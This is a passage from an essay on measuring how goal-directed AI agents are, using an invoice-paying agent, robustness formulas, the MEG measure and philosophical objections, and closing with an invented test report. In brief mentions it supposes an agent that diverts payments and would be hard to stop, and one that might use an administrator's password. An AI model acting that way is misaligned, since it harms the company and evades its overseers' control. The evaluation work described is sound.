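Whether a high degree of goal-directedness is good or bad depends on the target. The company wants suppliers to be paid, so it prefers higher rates. If the table instead showed how often the agents diverted money to the wrong account, the worst case would be the highest rate, which is 0.98 for A and 0.80 for B. But B would be harder to stop, since even a three-day outage would block it only three times in ten.

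### Kitano's general formula

The weighted averages are examples of a formula that the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed in 2007 to measure how well a living system keeps working when something disturbs it. *Evolving Robust Gene Regulatory Networks* uses it to score simulated gene circuits. In slightly simplified notation, it is

R = ∫_P ψ(p) · D(p) dp

R is the robustness of one system in performing one function against a set of disturbances P. The probability of disturbance p is ψ(p), and D(p) is how well the system performs the function under p. *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks* calls the definition very general, and it applies easily to AI agents. With five outage lengths, the integral becomes a sum of five products, which is how the tester got 0.93 and 0.79.

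The tester would have ranked B above A if she had used Kitano's own choice of D. *Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems* explains that he measured performance relative to the undisturbed system. If she treats one-minute outages as undisturbed operation and divides each agent's rates by its rate at that level, the ordinary-use average becomes 0.95 for A and 0.98 for B. B still gets fewer suppliers paid, but disturbances reduce its rate by a smaller proportion. A company buying an agent will probably care more about the original rates, while someone studying how much an agent depends on favourable conditions may prefer the relative ones.

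Kitano also set D to zero wherever the function has disappeared, even if an instrument would still give a reading. An animal that has lost control of its body temperature still has a temperature, but it is that of its surroundings. Similarly, a supplier may receive the money during an outage because the manager sent it by hand. The tester should count that run as a failure for the agent, so she has to check who made the payment.

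Engineering offers a good argument for weighting disturbances by how often they occur. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* notes that optimised systems are often sensitive to particular disturbances, but that this usually does little harm because those disturbances are rare. The argument is weaker for an agent that handles money, because one rare failure may cost more than a year of ordinary ones, and a fraudster who discovers the weakness can create the rare conditions on purpose.

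### The case for degrees

Lee and McShea summarise Braithwaite as identifying goal-directedness by movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances, and Sommerhoff as identifying it by behaviour that the system modifies to attain its goal. Sommerhoff later compared a chicken pecking at a grain with an imitation chicken in convincing feathers. An observer who saw each of them peck once might not notice a difference, but if someone moved the grain, the real chicken would adjust its aim.

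The simplest reason to think that goal-directedness comes in degrees is that some systems can reach their goals under more varied conditions than others. A chicken that can hit a grain anywhere within reach copes with more conditions than one that can hit only a grain straight ahead. If a system is goal-directed because it reaches its goal under varied conditions, then the first chicken seems more goal-directed than the second. According to Lee and McShea, most twentieth-century philosophers nevertheless treated goal-directedness as either present or absent.

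Lee and McShea argue for a continuum partly from everyday cases, such as sunflowers tracking the sun and a rabbit finding its way into a fenced garden, though they admit that this evidence is impressionistic. They also cite their own experiments, in which persistence and plasticity rose and fell with the circumstances. These results give their view some support, but an all-or-nothing property can also produce graded measurements, just as a radio that is either on or off sounds fainter from farther away. The experiments therefore support reporting degrees more strongly than they support the view that goal-directedness itself has no sharp boundary.

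The results also make it doubtful that one number is enough. The bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity, and the volunteer who searched for heat had the reverse pattern. Lee and McShea suggest that goal-directedness may be a composite, as some psychologists think intelligence is. They decline to say whether the person or the bacteria were more goal-directed, because the tasks were too different. For example, a person in the bacteria's chemical gradient would be worried about drowning rather than finding food.

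A degree can also describe an agent's internal structure rather than the range of conditions. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, relate the degree of agency to the number and depth of the layers of control inside the agent. The two scales can give different results. For example, a ball in an enormous bowl returns to the bottom from a huge range of positions, but it has no layers of control. A tester who reports a degree therefore has to say which kind she means.

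### Goal-directedness as predictability

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a graded measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It builds on Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in crediting a system with goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

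The calculation goes as follows.

1. Write down the suspected goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a score.
2. For every average score that an agent could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This produces a set of models, from very skilled to very unskilled, that assume as little as possible about the agent beyond its success.
3. Find the model that best predicts the real agent, and subtract the accuracy of random guessing.

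In symbols,

MEG_U(π) = max_m E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | s) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the agent's actual behaviour and m is one of the models from the second step. The sum runs over the agent's decisions D, where s is what the agent can observe at each decision and n_D is the number of options it has.

For example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid with cheese on either its left or its right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model does the same, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

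MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random. One of their experiments shows why mild tests provide so little evidence. In a simulated grid with a cliff to avoid, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated MEG for an agent that always acted optimally. The score fell as the goal became easier, because more ways of behaving would have reached it. But the score stayed high when they searched over many possible goals. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it appeared strongly directed towards those squares in particular.

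An agent gets the same MEG score for avoiding an outcome as for pursuing it equally reliably. A mouse that always walked away from the cheese would also score 0.69. If paying an invoice were a single choice between a route that works and one that doesn't, agent A would score about 0.60 both in one-minute outages, where it succeeds 98% of the time, and in three-day outages, where it succeeds 2% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that making the score negative whenever an agent does worse than chance would avoid this. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions, so raw scores from short and long tasks aren't comparable.

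A MEG score applies only to the conditions in which the tester measured it. Two almost identical agents can receive very different scores if different first moves take them to different parts of the environment. A low score may also mean only that the tester chose the wrong outcomes to measure. Any agent that never varies its choices is perfectly directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

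So far, MacDermott and colleagues have demonstrated MEG only on small problems. The calculation may be intractable for large ones. It also requires running different behaviours in the same environment, which can't be done with only records of an agent's past behaviour.

### The case for a yes or no

A company either lets an agent send payments or it doesn't, so somebody has to decide what score is high enough. A single score can also hide a severe failure. A manager who saw only A's average of 0.93 wouldn't know that it pays only one supplier in ten during a day-long outage. If the company required 90% at every level of disturbance, A would fail however rare such outages were.

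A sharp distinction also has philosophical support. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau takes it as obvious that a woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed and that a pendulum coming to rest is not. But the pendulum, like the ball in the bowl, passes the usual behavioural tests. Philosophers have tried to exclude it by requiring more complexity, such as at least two independent restoring forces. Bedau replies with a pendulum that has a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back, yet nobody would say that the magnet had given the pendulum a goal.

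Bedau traces the trouble to the attempt to define goals without reference to value. If he is right, no response curve can show that a system has a goal in his sense, however many disturbances the tester tries. The company can still decide whether to use the agent, because software that keeps sending money to the wrong account is dangerous even if, like the pendulum, it has no goal in that sense.

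A distinction can have borderline cases and still leave clear cases on either side, so a cut-off does not require a sharp boundary in nature. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) makes this point about the distinction between animals that really have intentions and those that only behave as if they did. Similarly, Agent A clearly passes a cut-off of 0.5 in hour-long outages and clearly fails it in day-long ones.

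Chance can decide the verdict when an agent's true success rate is close to the pass mark. An agent with a true success rate of 88% will reach a pass mark of 90% in about a third of tests with 100 runs. The tester can guard against this by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to clear the mark, but she will then reject some agents that are good enough.

A yes can also come with conditions. The company could use A for outages of up to an hour, where it performs almost perfectly, and have staff take over after that to avoid its collapse. The company could see this option from the curve, but not from an average of 0.93 or a flat rejection.

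### An objection to measuring goal-directedness

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. In their view, a measurement measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and models with other goals may fit it just as well.

Rajcic and Søgaard's claim is subtler than a view that Bedau considers and rejects, that a system is goal-directed only if people take an interest in the state it returns to. Bedau objects that undiscovered species have goals that nobody takes an interest in, and that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal. Neither objection applies to their claim, which is about the fit between a model and a system.

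One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. All paths are equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as the best possible pursuit of it. They say an unqualified definition would make any agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. They concede in a footnote that MEG is zero in this case, as MacDermott and colleagues proved, but object that zero is also the maximum here, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed.

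It seems better to treat a score of zero out of a possible zero as an absence of evidence, like a student's mark on an exam with no questions. The example does show that nobody can tell whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it only in that grid. A tester could find out by adding cheese and seeing whether the mouse changes course.

The mouse might even be searching hard for cheese that isn't there, and then it would be wrong to score its pursuit as zero. Lee and McShea recount that the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this kind of case in 1959, when he pointed out that people can be guided by things that don't exist, such as the Holy Grail.

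In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random and optimal behaviour again coincide. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we set up the model, especially on what we mean by affecting the outcome.

The definition of MEG gives a clearer answer than they allow. If the target is just to end up in the black hole, every behaviour has the same average score. The only model of a goal-seeker is then the completely random one, which predicts no better than chance, so MEG is zero. If the target is to get there quickly, some moves are better than others and MEG may be positive. The two targets pose different questions, and a tester who has written down her target knows which one she is asking.

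Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger point when they ask how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. The invoice agent may be trying to pay the supplier, to pay by Friday, or to avoid a complaint. The tester can distinguish some of these goals, for instance by letting Friday pass and seeing whether the agent still pays. But she can always invent a finer description that fits everything she has seen. Okasha agrees that behaviour heavily underdetermines the goal, and thinks appealing to hypothetical behaviour may help only to some extent.

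They also object that MEG is designed for one agent whose success doesn't depend on other agents' decisions. When two mice watch each other and compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's. Existing methods for solving such problems quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. The same difficulty would arise if a second AI agent approved the invoice agent's payments. A tester could still run the two agents together and count how many suppliers got paid, but she would have to attribute the result to the pair.

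### Verdicts relative to a stated range

A defender of measurement can reply that a verdict may depend on the tester's choices and still be true or false once she has made them. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but a driver who says she was doing 50 relative to the road can be wrong. Biologists and engineers treat robustness the same way. Ay (2020) writes in *Ingredients for robustness* that it "always refers to a set of perturbations".

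A tester might claim that agent A gets the supplier paid at least 90% of the time in outages of up to an hour. Another tester can check this by repeating the test with the same version of the agent and the same kinds of invoice. If the agent succeeds only 70% of the time over many runs, the claim is false for those conditions, whatever either tester believes about minds.

Such a claim can remain true even if we change our minds about how the system works. Okasha describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which makes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey and appears to plan them. Experiments showed that it uses a simple rule based on whether it can see horizontal lines. The spider still gets around those obstacles, but the prediction for new ones changes, because an experimenter who knows the rule can try to arrange the lines to lead the spider the wrong way.

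The reply works less well for comparisons. "A is more robust than B" is true with ordinary-use weights and false with equal ones. The right weights depend on how often the company has outages and how much it minds each kind of failure, not on any fact about the agents. A comparison is therefore true or false only if the tester specifies the weights as part of it.

The target needs to be defined just as precisely. If one tester counts an invoice as paid when the agent sends the money, and another when the supplier receives it, they may reach opposite verdicts on the same run even though neither made a mistake.

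A true claim about a range of conditions may also be weaker than what readers understand by "goal-directed", since one can make such a claim even about the ball in the bowl. Okasha thinks that treating goal-directedness as an objective feature of the world is defensible only if goal-directed processes share some internal feature, most plausibly a representation of the goal that helps produce the behaviour. A behavioural test alone cannot establish that they share such a feature.

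Examining an agent's internals may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Those programs did no better than chance. The result is fairly narrow, since the networks were simple and the programs saw only their weights, not their activity. But it shows that a goal need not be obvious from a network's weights.

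In practice, Rajcic and Søgaard are close to the position they criticise. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state the assumptions prominently and use them only in suitable settings. They also recommend simulating agents in realistic surroundings and watching for features such as persistence. A tester who states her range and her target can accept all of this, as long as she doesn't claim that her number describes the agent in every setting.

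### A model report

The following report on agent A is invented, but a real one could take the same form. The tester ran the agent on 200 different invoices at each disturbance level and compared the results with those of 200 undisturbed runs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The right supplier receives the right amount by a permitted route within five working days |
| Scale | Length of an outage in the main payment service |
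| Tested range | Five lengths from one minute to three days, with a second permitted payment route open throughout |
| Undisturbed success | 98% |
| Response curve, with 95% intervals | 1 minute: 98% (95 to 99). 10 minutes: 97% (94 to 99). 1 hour: 95% (91 to 97). 1 day: 10% (7 to 15). 3 days: 2% (1 to 5) |
| Breaking point | Between one hour and one day, for a pass mark of 90% that the tester set beforehand |
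| Likely cause of failure | Not knowing about the second route. In 170 of the 180 failures at one day, the agent retried the main service until evening and then dropped the invoice. In 50 new runs with a note describing the second route, it paid 43 suppliers |
| Untested conditions | Outages between one hour and one day or longer than three days; outages combined with other faults; urgent deadlines; all permitted routes closed; later versions of the agent |
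| Verdict | Suitable for unattended use in outages of up to an hour. Staff should take over after that |

The tester gives the breaking point as an interval because the data don't support anything more exact. If she drew a straight line between the two rates on either side of the drop, success would fall below 90% after about 2 hours and 20 minutes. If she first put the lengths on a logarithmic scale, which is just as reasonable, it would fall below 90% after about 1 hour and 10 minutes. Runs at two, four and eight hours would narrow the interval far better than choosing between the two lines.

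The entry on cause is less certain than the curve. The note helped a lot, which suggests the agent was trying to get suppliers paid but didn't know how. But the note may also have worked as an instruction to keep going. The tester could check this by giving the agent a note of the same length that tells it to keep trying but doesn't mention the second route.

If the agent never used the administrator's password in these runs, the tester could report that, but only along with the fact that a permitted route was always open.

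With a pass mark of 90%, a report on agent B would give no breaking point, because B falls short of the mark even in one-minute outages. Most of B's failures probably have little to do with outages, since it already misses one payment in five at the mildest level and only three in ten at the most severe. Its tester should first find out why it fails when there is no outage.
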